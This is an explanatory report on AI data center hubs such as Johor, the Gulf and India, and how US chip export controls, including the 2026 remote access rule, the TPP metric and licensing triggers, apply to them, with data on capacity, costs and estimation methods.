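# Compute hubs outside the United States and China and their role in chip export controls

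## AI chips, data centers and the rules on exporting them

Compute hubs are countries outside the United States and China that host AI data centers large enough to matter to foreign users. The main ones are Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil. None of them designs the leading AI chips, so their data centers run on imported chips, which remain subject to United States export rules wherever they go.

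It can be hard to tell which government can block the use of an AI chip, and when. Nvidia, in California, may design a chip that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan, an operator installs in a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a company in Shanghai rents over the internet. A government could step in when the chip leaves Taiwan, when it arrives in Malaysia, when the operator signs the rental contract, or months later if the operator changes customers. The US government claims authority at all of these points, even if the chip has never been on US soil. Until recently, though, its power mainly covered the movement of the chip and whoever received it. A US licence requirement has plainly covered the rental only since 19 November 2026, when the remote access rule took effect.

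### From the chip to the cloud

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. A model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and running it consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does many thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Training adjusts the stored numbers over repeated passes through a large amount of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

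Nvidia's H100 is the standard example of an AI chip. Nvidia lists it with 80 gigabytes of memory, a maximum power draw of 700 watts and a link that moves 900 gigabytes a second between neighbouring chips. The link matters because large models do not fit on one chip and must be spread over many. Nvidia and its partners therefore sell the H100 in servers of four or eight. Technicians mount the servers in racks, metal cabinets with shared power and network equipment, and cable the racks together so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

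A data center is the building that houses the racks, along with its grid connection, cooling plant and fibre links. In *AI Chip Sales*, its database of chip shipments, the research group Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At that ratio, an eight-chip H100 server, whose chips draw 5.6 kilowatts, needs about 11 kilowatts from the grid, and a 100-megawatt site could run around 70,000 H100s.

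Customers can use a data center in two ways. Under colocation, they rent space, power and cooling and bring their own servers, so somebody has to ship them chips. With a cloud service, the operator keeps the machines and sells time on them, and the customer sends in data and programs and gets back results or a trained model. Export law developed around goods that cross borders, but a cloud customer receives only information.

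### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, the US government needs a number. The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In its revision of the chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) settled on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

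MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers count this as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the advertised figure in teraFLOPS or TOPS. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

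There is one trap in the data sheet. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers, but both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. BIS counts only dense operations, without the shortcut. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, gives the correction: without sparsity the values are half. The calculation for the H100 is then:

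- at 16 bits, 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 teraFLOPS, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits, 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 teraFLOPS, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The two answers agree because halving the bit length doubles the speed. BIS multiplies speed by bit length so that a maker cannot bring a chip under the limit by quoting its speed in a different format. BIS set the main limit at 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than threefold. A smaller chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is also controlled if it has enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, which makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The controls also cover computers that contain a controlled chip, including servers and racks.

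TPP measures only arithmetic, so a chip can have a high score and still sit idle while it waits for data from memory. BIS partly acknowledged this in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on some sales to China but set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP.

Researchers prefer to count stocks of mixed chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The choice of unit can change a total considerably. For the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, and counted these as 2 million H100-equivalents.

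H100-equivalents and TPP usually rank chips the same way because both are based on a chip's specified peak performance. One H100-equivalent is about 15,800 TPP. Actual performance can fall well below the specified peak. H100-equivalents can't be converted to megawatts at a fixed rate, because chips differ in how much computation they do per watt. Estimates of a country's computing capacity based on its power supply therefore depend on a guess about which chips its data centers use.

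### Why Washington restricts China's computing power

The stated purpose of the export controls is military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present regime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which the state draws on civilian companies and research to modernise its armed forces. A year later, BIS said that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. By November 2026, the stated concerns also included cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

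The controls reach Chinese internet companies with no declared defence work because, if the worry is military-civil fusion, a customer's civilian business offers little reassurance. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim more broadly than BIS does, as limiting Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. This broader description seems to fit how the rules work in practice better than BIS's does.

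The usual objection to export controls is that they leave the Chinese market to Chinese chip makers, which speeds up the switch to domestic chips that the controls are meant to prevent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that even Huawei's peak output will fall well short of Chinese demand, so selling American chips to China would add to the country's total supply and do little to slow its efforts to make its own.

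### How US rules follow a chip abroad

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, such as the sale of a server by one Malaysian company to another, even if the server stays where it is.

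All this applies only if the chip is "subject to the EAR." The foreign direct product rule can bring a chip made in Taiwan under the EAR. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* puts an item made abroad under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so in practice the rule covers the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia.

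The section contains several versions of the rule, each combining a product scope (what the item is) with a country scope (where it is going). The version for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide, and according to Morrison Foerster the November 2026 rule left that scope unchanged. To determine whether a shipment subject to the EAR needs a licence, the exporter has to check the item's classification, the destination, the user and the use, and then whether an exception applies.

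BIS sorts countries into lettered groups to decide where licences are needed. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain other countries that raise security or missile-proliferation concerns, and A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners. From November 2023 the chip controls covered countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. They therefore applied to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which were in D:4, but not to Malaysia or Singapore.

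When an export needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless BIS finds a problem. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can generally expect a refusal, and few companies will plan a data center that depends on an exception. Case-by-case review falls between the two.

Many of the obligations also depend on what the exporter knew. The EAR's definition of "knowledge", quoted by the law practice GW Thompson Law, covers both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability". A post on NYU Compliance & Enforcement explains that the two count equally, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. In an example GW Thompson Law gives from outside the chip trade, BIS concluded that a company called Unisol knew its sale of cameras was illegal because another company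 had notified it, although it was unclear whether anyone at Unisol had read the message.

Washington has leverage over buyers who want more chips, but none of this lets US officials shut down a server in Johor. The remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the measures BIS may take against countries that tolerate evasion: import restrictions, new licence requirements on chips, and a lower standing in the export control system. Foreign companies involved risk being added to the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled exports and are often refused one.

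### Destination, end user and end use

An exporter may need a licence because of where a chip is going, who will receive it, or what it will be used for. Most disputes about compute hubs are over which of these applies.

| Trigger | What the exporter has to ask | Examples from the chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Which country is the chip going to? | China since October 2022; Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil since November 2026, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies that depends on reporting |
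| End user | Who will receive it? | Organisations on the Entity List; companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips go |
| End use | What will it be used for? | A supercomputer in China since October 2022; since November 2026, a data center anywhere that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country |

Suppose the Shanghai company sets up a Malaysian subsidiary and buys the servers itself. The end-user trigger still applies, because the headquarters test depends on where the parent company is based. Getting a license can even be harder for a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia than for a user in China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to export Nvidia H200s from the United States to a user in China can get case-by-case review,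 subject to a long list of conditions, but an application to send the same chips to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

Now suppose a Malaysian operator buys the servers and the Shanghai company only rents time. The destination is Malaysia and the recipient is Malaysian. Until November 2026 neither fact called for a licence in any rule that BIS was enforcing, and the Chinese customer received no chip. An end-use control can reach this case because it looks at what the data center does for its customers. BIS gave this as its reason for the new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026): third-country data centers should not offer a way around the limits on physical shipments. (The odd vocabulary comes from an executive order under which BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial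 Intelligence".)

End use is the hardest trigger to enforce. Shipping papers show the destination, and company registers often show the parent company. But end use depends on what the operator does later and which customers it serves, and it can change after delivery with no visible sign. The "knowledge" standard therefore matters most for end use.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS built these rules up in steps, and not always in the same direction.

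- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced chips, and computers containing them, bound for China, and added the supercomputer end-use control.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the performance test around TPP and extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
- October 2024: With its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, BIS created a programme that lets pre-approved foreign data centers receive chips more quickly.
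- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and wrote new foreign direct product rules for chip-making equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, and in the same week set out checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
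- May 2025: BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS moved exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS brought remote access under an end-use control, required licences for five hub countries and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

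## Why data centers are being built in third countries

*The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, reports that in 2025 the United States held about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China 14 percent, and all other countries together little more than a tenth. American companies fund much of the data center construction worldwide, and they could avoid export licences by building only in the United States. But the US grid cannot supply power as fast as they want it, lawmakers in several states have proposed bills to block new data centers, and some foreign customers need their data processed nearby or must by law keep it in their own country. Chinese companies also look abroad because a data center in Malaysia, for example, could let them use chips they cannot import.

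If Johor's data centers were built because Singapore ran short of land and electricity, tighter export rules will mostly change who rents them. But the rules could leave some of them empty if they were built because Chinese companies cannot buy chips at home.

### How a developer chooses a site

Developers tend to consider electricity first. A large site needs a grid connection, which can require new transmission lines and large transformers, and in North America the wait for a large transformer averages more than two years and can reach five. A developer who can't wait may install gas turbines on the site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that this can bring the first chips into operation a year or more sooner. This power costs more per kilowatt-hour, however, and the biggest turbines have waiting lists of two to three years. Governments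 differ a lot in their ability to shorten the wait for power. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments.

Land is a small share of a data center's cost, but a lack of water can stop a project. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from AMRO, the economic research office that monitors South-east Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, estimates that every 100 megawatts of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day for cooling. That figure assumes evaporative cooling. Closed cooling loops use much less water, and some operators use treated wastewater.

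Governments also spend heavily on tax breaks to attract data centers. Malaysia offers new data center companies a choice between a special income tax rate of 10 or 15 percent and an allowance worth 60 or 100 percent of their capital spending. India has gone further by offering a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign operators serving global customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, and consider it poor value for Indian taxpayers.

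How far a data center can be from its customers depends on the work it does. Training doesn't require quick responses, so it can be done almost anywhere with power. Even for inference, network delay (latency) rarely matters today, though it would for live translation or for robots controlled from a data center. Privacy and data sovereignty laws restrict location more than latency does, because they can require some work to stay inside a country.

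Political risk is another factor, ranging from local opposition to military attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold afterward, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

Developers have to settle access to chips early, even though the chips usually arrive when the building is nearly finished. Bank of America estimates that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost of a current AI data center. A developer who fails to get an export licence at that late stage is left with a building but not the chips it was built for. From November 2023 to November 2026, this risk gave Malaysia an advantage, because exporters needed a licence to ship chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia but generally not to Johor.

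### What a year's delay costs

To weigh these factors against one another, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of one hypothetical data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The site draws 100 megawatts, runs Nvidia's GB200 chips, and belongs to a hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud companies) that pays from its own cash. They add up construction, equipment, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over twelve years, with new chips every four years. They add a final value of eight times average annual operating earnings and discount everything at 6 percent a year after inflation. For each country, they average two cases, one in which the owner waits for grid power and one in which gas turbines supply power in the meantime.

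On the revenue side they assume that a chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time. That gives nearly $200 million a month when the site first reaches full capacity. Over its life the US version is worth roughly $10 billion, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate how much of that various misfortunes would destroy:

| Change at the US site | Loss of life-cycle value |
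|---|---|
| Opening delayed by one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening delayed by six months | $353 million |
| State tax incentives removed | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, 60 percent of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate, compared with Finland | $60 million |

The paper concludes that "time to power", the wait until the chips are running, is the most important factor a government can influence. On these numbers, a company should be willing to pay double the US electricity price if that gets the site running a year sooner.

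Most of the one-year figure can be reproduced on the back of an envelope. If a project worth $10 billion happens a year later and is otherwise identical, discounting at 6 percent cuts its present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 percent, which is about $570 million. So the headline number is largely the discount rate in another form. A smaller operator who has to borrow at 10 percent would lose about 9 percent. The calculation also leaves out something that makes delay worse for an AI developer, which is that a competitor may train a better model in the meantime. (The six-month and one-year losses don't scale neatly because the model discounts year by year, which the authors acknowledge.)

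The UAE comes first in the ranking, with a life-cycle value about 3.5 percent above that of the United States in second place. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. The order largely follows construction times. A project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States would rise to first if it built nine months faster and fall to fifth if it built a year slower. India would rise to second if it built a year faster.

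The baseline does not include the war with Iran. With a six-month delay and somewhat more expensive construction and war insurance, the UAE falls 1.7 percent behind the United States. If the war lasts longer and the delay is one year, the UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind.

The UAE's 3.5 percent lead is small enough that differences in revenue between countries could easily outweigh it. The authors assume that a data center earns the same revenue in every country, but they also find that 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent. When they checked cloud prices in January 2026, most of the countries fell within a 10 percent band and South Korea was 23 percent higher. The authors also have only moderate-to-low confidence in their construction times outside the United States, and the figure for Indian sites that wait for the grid comes mainly from two projects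 by a single company, Colt.

For compute hubs, the larger gaps are in what the model omits. Its ten countries do not include Malaysia, Japan, Saudi Arabia or Brazil, and its listed inputs do not include export licences. The model assumes that chips cost much the same everywhere, which is true only for buyers who are allowed to have them. A six-month delay to a licence should cost about as much as a six-month delay to a transformer, so by the model's logic US licensing decisions can move a country several places in the ranking. The model also measures time only from the point when a project has its main permits and a source of power, which excludes earlier obstacles such as refusals over water use or a year of disputes with residents.

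### Johor

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. In 2020 it had almost no data centers. By 2024 it had twelve, with a combined capacity of 397 megawatts, close to 80 percent of Malaysia's operating total. The area around Kuala Lumpur had three times as many data centers, but their combined capacity was only 107 megawatts.

Limits on building in Singapore caused much of this growth. The city has many undersea cables and many of the region's customers, but after a decade of building it was short of land, water and electricity, and from 2019 to 2022 it stopped approving large new data centers. Developers moved across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, where they could still use Singapore's cables and call on its engineers in an emergency. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), Johor gained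 $35 billion in investment from the moratorium. Both American companies (Amazon and Microsoft) and Chinese ones (Tencent and Alibaba) came. Singapore has since resumed approvals, but with sustainability conditions that AMRO thinks hyperscalers may find uneconomic.

Johor is also cheaper than Singapore. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports that industrial electricity cost 6 to 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia in 2025, against 21 to 24 cents in Singapore. For a site drawing 100 megawatts around the clock, a gap of 15 cents comes to about $130 million a year, which is less than one month's revenue for the new site in the Carnegie model. Construction costs do not seem decisive either, since Malaysia leads the region in announced capacity even though the Philippines is cheaper to build in. The price gap probably mattered less than Johor's willingness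 to issue permits when Singapore would not.

It is surprisingly hard to say how big Johor's industry now is, because published figures mix running machines with hopes.

| What is counted | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Running in Johor, 2024 | 397 MW |
| Running in all Malaysia, end of 2025 | 860–1,000 MW |
| Under construction in Johor, November 2025 | about 700 MW |
| Planned or announced in Johor but not begun, November 2025 | about 3,300 MW |
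| AMRO's projection for all Malaysia, 2029 | 3,000–4,000 MW |
| Johor if everything planned goes ahead, estimated by the property consultancy JLL, July 2026 | 7,000 MW |
| Maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centers, given by the trade minister, November 2026 | about 23,500 MW |

The last figure presumably includes power that operators have requested or reserved for later. It cannot cover only machines that are already running, because all the power stations in Peninsular Malaysia have a combined capacity of about 27,000 megawatts. JLL's figure of 7,000 megawatts is eight times its count of current capacity, which implies that Johor had somewhat under 900 megawatts running in mid-2026.

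The rest of South-east Asia shows the same gap between plans and buildings. Stan reports a count by the research firm Arizton of 306 data centers running in the region and 173 more in the pipeline, with nearly four times as much capacity planned as in operation. More than 6,000 megawatts of the announced capacity is in Malaysia, most of it in Johor. (Arizton's forecast for the whole Malaysian market in 2031 is 679 megawatts, less than the country was already running in 2025, so it presumably measures something narrower.)

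Investment approvals indicate timing better, although they don't measure spending and Johor's totals cover every industry. Johor approved RM48.5 billion in 2024 and RM91.1 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Invest Johor's *Johor-Singapore SEZ’s RM68 billion fuels state’s record investment haul as interest swells*. Its 2025 total was RM110.0 billion (about $27 billion), the highest of any Malaysian state, according to the agency's *Johor leads Malaysia with RM110.0 billion in approved investments in 2025*, which leaves only about RM19 billion for the last quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Johor approved RM16.9 billion, half as much as Selangor, according to The Star's *Malaysia secures RM92.8bil approved investments in 1Q 2026* (2026).

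The federal government has published national figures specifically for data centers and cloud computing in 2026. Approved investment was RM95.8 billion in the first half of the year, nearly 44 percent of all approvals, according to Business Today's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026). By the end of September the total had reached RM123.5 billion across 86 projects, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). That leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, roughly a fifth of that quarter's approvals. Large projects make quarterly figures volatile, but both series had fallen from their peaks before the United States published its remote access rule in November.

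In the special economic zone that Johor shares with Singapore, companies had carried out about 45 percent of the RM88.83 billion in investment approved between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Johor-Singapore economic zone records 21.8 bln USD in approved investments* (2026). In October 2026, seven banks lent a further RM15 billion to DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, doubling its financing for Johor, as Hsiao reports in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026).

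Electricity supply could limit data center growth in Johor before demand does. By December 2024, data centers had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts, around 40 percent of the peninsula's generating capacity. Malaysia plans to add 6,000 to 8,000 megawatts of gas-fired power by 2030, but it is also closing coal plants. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to use about 40 percent of Johor's electricity by 2035 (reported in Hsiao 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*).

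Water is the more contentious issue locally, though current use is small. In November 2026 Johor's 19 operating data centers had approval for 21.277 million litres a day, or 1.05 percent of the state's treated water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). The operators had asked for 73.088 million, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). The worry is future demand. At AMRO's ratio of 4.2 million litres per 100 megawatts, JLL's 7,000 megawatts would need about 294 million litres a day, around 14 percent of present output, unless the new sites use different cooling methods.

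Johor rejected around 30 percent of the data center applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. Late in 2025 the state banned the two classes of data center that use the most water, which can need up to 50 million litres a day each. Developers must now show where a new project's electricity will come from, and increasingly it has to be renewable. Residents of southern Johor have protested against one complex, in the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. In October 2026 a federal minister told parliament that states sometimes approve such projects without considering the available water supply, as Alhadjri reports in *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (2026).

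Data centers bring mixed economic returns to host countries, which makes refusing them easier to defend. AMRO estimates that only about 30 percent of the value added from building a data center stays in Malaysia, because nearly all the equipment is imported, and most sites employ just 30 to 50 permanent staff. Once a site is running, around 70 percent of its operating expenses are spent locally, mainly on rent and utilities.

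### The Gulf, India, South Korea, Japan and Brazil

The Gulf states offer cheap energy, state capital and governments that can overrule objections. Their best-known project is OpenAI's planned one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which Iran's military has publicly threatened. The site would have more capacity than all the data centers JLL counts as running in Johor today. The Emirates also invest abroad, including in a joint data center venture with France worth more than $30 billion. Apart from the war, the small size of the Gulf's power systems may be a problem. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the region could host as many data centers as the world will want.

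India has the electricity, low construction costs, a large home market and the tax holiday, but building there is slow. Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site there, while OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its campus in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months. A typical transmission line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months, not counting delays from land disputes.

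South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI processors need, yet in June 2026 it had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The most likely reason is delays in expanding the power grid. More than half of the country's power upgrade projects have run late in recent years, and one power line to the capital region is eight years behind schedule. High cloud prices suggest that there is demand for computing power.

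Japan hosts data centers and also invests in other hubs. Its companies had RM4.8 billion of investments in Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2025, according to MIDA (2025), the Malaysian investment authority, and the Japanese group NTT operates data centers in Johor. Japan has a large domestic market of customers who prefer nearby computing, but it is prone to earthquakes, a risk that AMRO considers largely absent in Malaysia. Brazil's main attraction is its hydroelectric, wind and solar power. It is far from the Asian customers Johor serves, so it suits training, or inference for Latin America.

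### Demand with and without export controls

Much of the demand for hubs has nothing to do with export controls. Singapore's moratorium on new data centers began three years before the first chip controls of October 2022, so demand would have spilled over into Johor anyway. Data laws and the shortage of power in the United States would also push companies abroad without the controls. Some Chinese demand is also unrelated to them, because Chinese internet companies have customers in Southeast Asia. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian data centers host social media and e-commerce services as well as AI, so a Chinese company may lease space there for reasons other than access to restricted chips.

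Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough land and power to run every chip it can plausibly make. A Shanghai company training a model for the Chinese market therefore has little reason to do so in Johor, except that the chips are there. According to AMRO, the technological split between the United States and China makes Malaysia more attractive, because both sides regard Malaysia as neutral.

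Nobody has a good estimate of how large this second kind of demand is. The boldest figure comes from an unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data center project, based in Shanghai. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen" under the new US rules, because operators had reserved large amounts of electricity and earmarked half of it for Chinese clients. His figure is a guess, and it covers contracts for future capacity, not data centers in use. Reservations are also a poor guide to real demand anywhere. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data center power requests disappear once developers have to pay for them, so half of South-east Asia's planned capacity could go unbuilt even without the US rules.

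Controls have also reduced demand in some places. Licence requirements for the UAE and Saudi Arabia may have diverted projects from the Gulf to Malaysia. If so, the controls caused some of the growth in Johor that involves no Chinese company, and subtracting the Chinese tenants would not show what the region would look like without the controls.

Approved American investment in Malaysia rose from RM11.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to about RM60 billion in the same months of 2026, while approved Chinese investment rose only from RM35.8 billion to about RM38 billion. These totals are weak evidence against the idea that evasion of export controls drives the data center boom, because they cover all industries and record who invests rather than who rents the data centers. A Singaporean developer may build for a Chinese tenant, and the investment authority will count the money as Singaporean.

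Contracts and timing would provide better evidence. If Chinese companies consistently pay more to rent the same model of chip in Johor than companies that are free to rent anywhere, the difference is a rough measure of what the controls are worth as a source of business. Operators' records of how the chips are used would also help, since answering queries from Jakarta is ordinary regional business, while months of training for a company in Shanghai probably isn't.

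Two rule changes could help show how much of the demand export controls created. The first is BIS's relaxed policy on H200 sales to China. If Chinese companies rent abroad mainly because they cannot buy the chips, deliveries of H200s to China should reduce their demand for that chip in Malaysia. The remote access rule of November 2026 is a stronger test, because it affects Chinese customers far more than others. If the controls created much of the demand, sites with mostly Chinese tenants should lose customers and financing, while similar neighbouring sites with the same grid and water supply should not. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers could now struggle to secure funding. If the neighbouring sites slow down just as much, the more likely causes are electricity, water or too many speculative plans.

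## How much computing power the hubs hold

About 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe probably has 5 percentage points of the remaining 18 or so, which leaves about 13 for the hubs and countries such as Canada and South Korea.

The split of the 13 percent among individual countries is much less certain. Operators seldom say which chips they run, and published national totals often combine machines already running with data centers that nobody has started building. The errors can be so large that one 2025 ranking listed the United Arab Emirates as having more computing power than the whole world had.

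### Announced, contracted, built and running

A hub's total capacity depends on which stage of each project is counted. A developer usually announces a size first, then signs for electricity, builds the data center, and finally switches on the chips. Empyrion Digital, for example, has announced a 200-megawatt campus in Johor. Malaysia's national utility has initially allocated it 145 megawatts, and the earliest date for first power was September 2026, according to w.media's *Empyrion Digital launches 200MW data center in Johor*. In mid-2026, the campus would therefore have added 200 megawatts to a Malaysian total based on announcements, 145 to one based on allocated electricity, and none to one based on operating capacity.

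The largest documented AI site in Johor was built in stages over more than three years. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* page, which covers one of DayOne's campuses, dates the start of land clearing to June 2023. By the end of 2024, two buildings were running, with 50 megawatts of IT power (electricity for the computers, excluding cooling) and about 34,000 H100-equivalents. Four more buildings brought the site to 240 megawatts in January 2026, and another four brought it to 473 megawatts and 584,000 H100-equivalents in October.

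That last step is partly a guess, because the newest satellite image on the page dates from March 2026. Epoch AI judged in April that the four buildings were nearly finished, then allowed three months to complete them and three more to reach full capacity, which gives October. The schedule is reasonable, but about half of the site's computing power depends on it. The evidence is better for Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* page dates the third building there to 17 April 2026, when DayOne posted a video showing the cooling fans running on all three buildings.

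A running data center may also have little to do with AI. Ordinary cloud data centers store files, serve web pages and run company software on conventional processors, and they tend to be smaller than AI sites. Fortune (2025) puts a medium-size data center at 40 to 50 megawatts and a large AI site at up to 500. Epoch AI leaves out three older buildings at Nusajaya because the newer phase was reportedly the first in the region that could support large-scale AI computing. Some AI chips are in ordinary data centers, though Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's place in AI, expects their share to be small.

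Data center counts are nearly useless for measuring AI computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The count includes data centers of every kind, so it gives very little indication of how many AI chips a country has.

### Four ways to estimate a country's computing power

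One way to estimate each country's computing power is to add up its known clusters, which are groups of AI chips wired together to work on the same job. Researchers find clusters in press releases, news stories and company filings, and record each one's chips and location. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a database of more than 500 clusters. It is a good record of public statements, but it misses clusters that nobody has disclosed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the accompanying paper, estimates that the database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025.

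According to the paper, the split between countries is still broadly representative. That may hold for the United States, where errors average out over hundreds of entries. It is less plausible for a small hub, where adding one missing campus can multiply the total several times over. Secrecy also varies, since a Gulf government that wants investors will announce its project, while an operator with a Chinese tenant has good reason to keep quiet. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures in the data as a lower bound.

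AI chips give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate a data centre's IT power from these images. An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and fans, and uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. Dividing that figure by a small allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies gives the IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which their model estimated 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit document gives almost exactly the same figure.

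Estimates of a data center's power based on its visible cooling equipment can be wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

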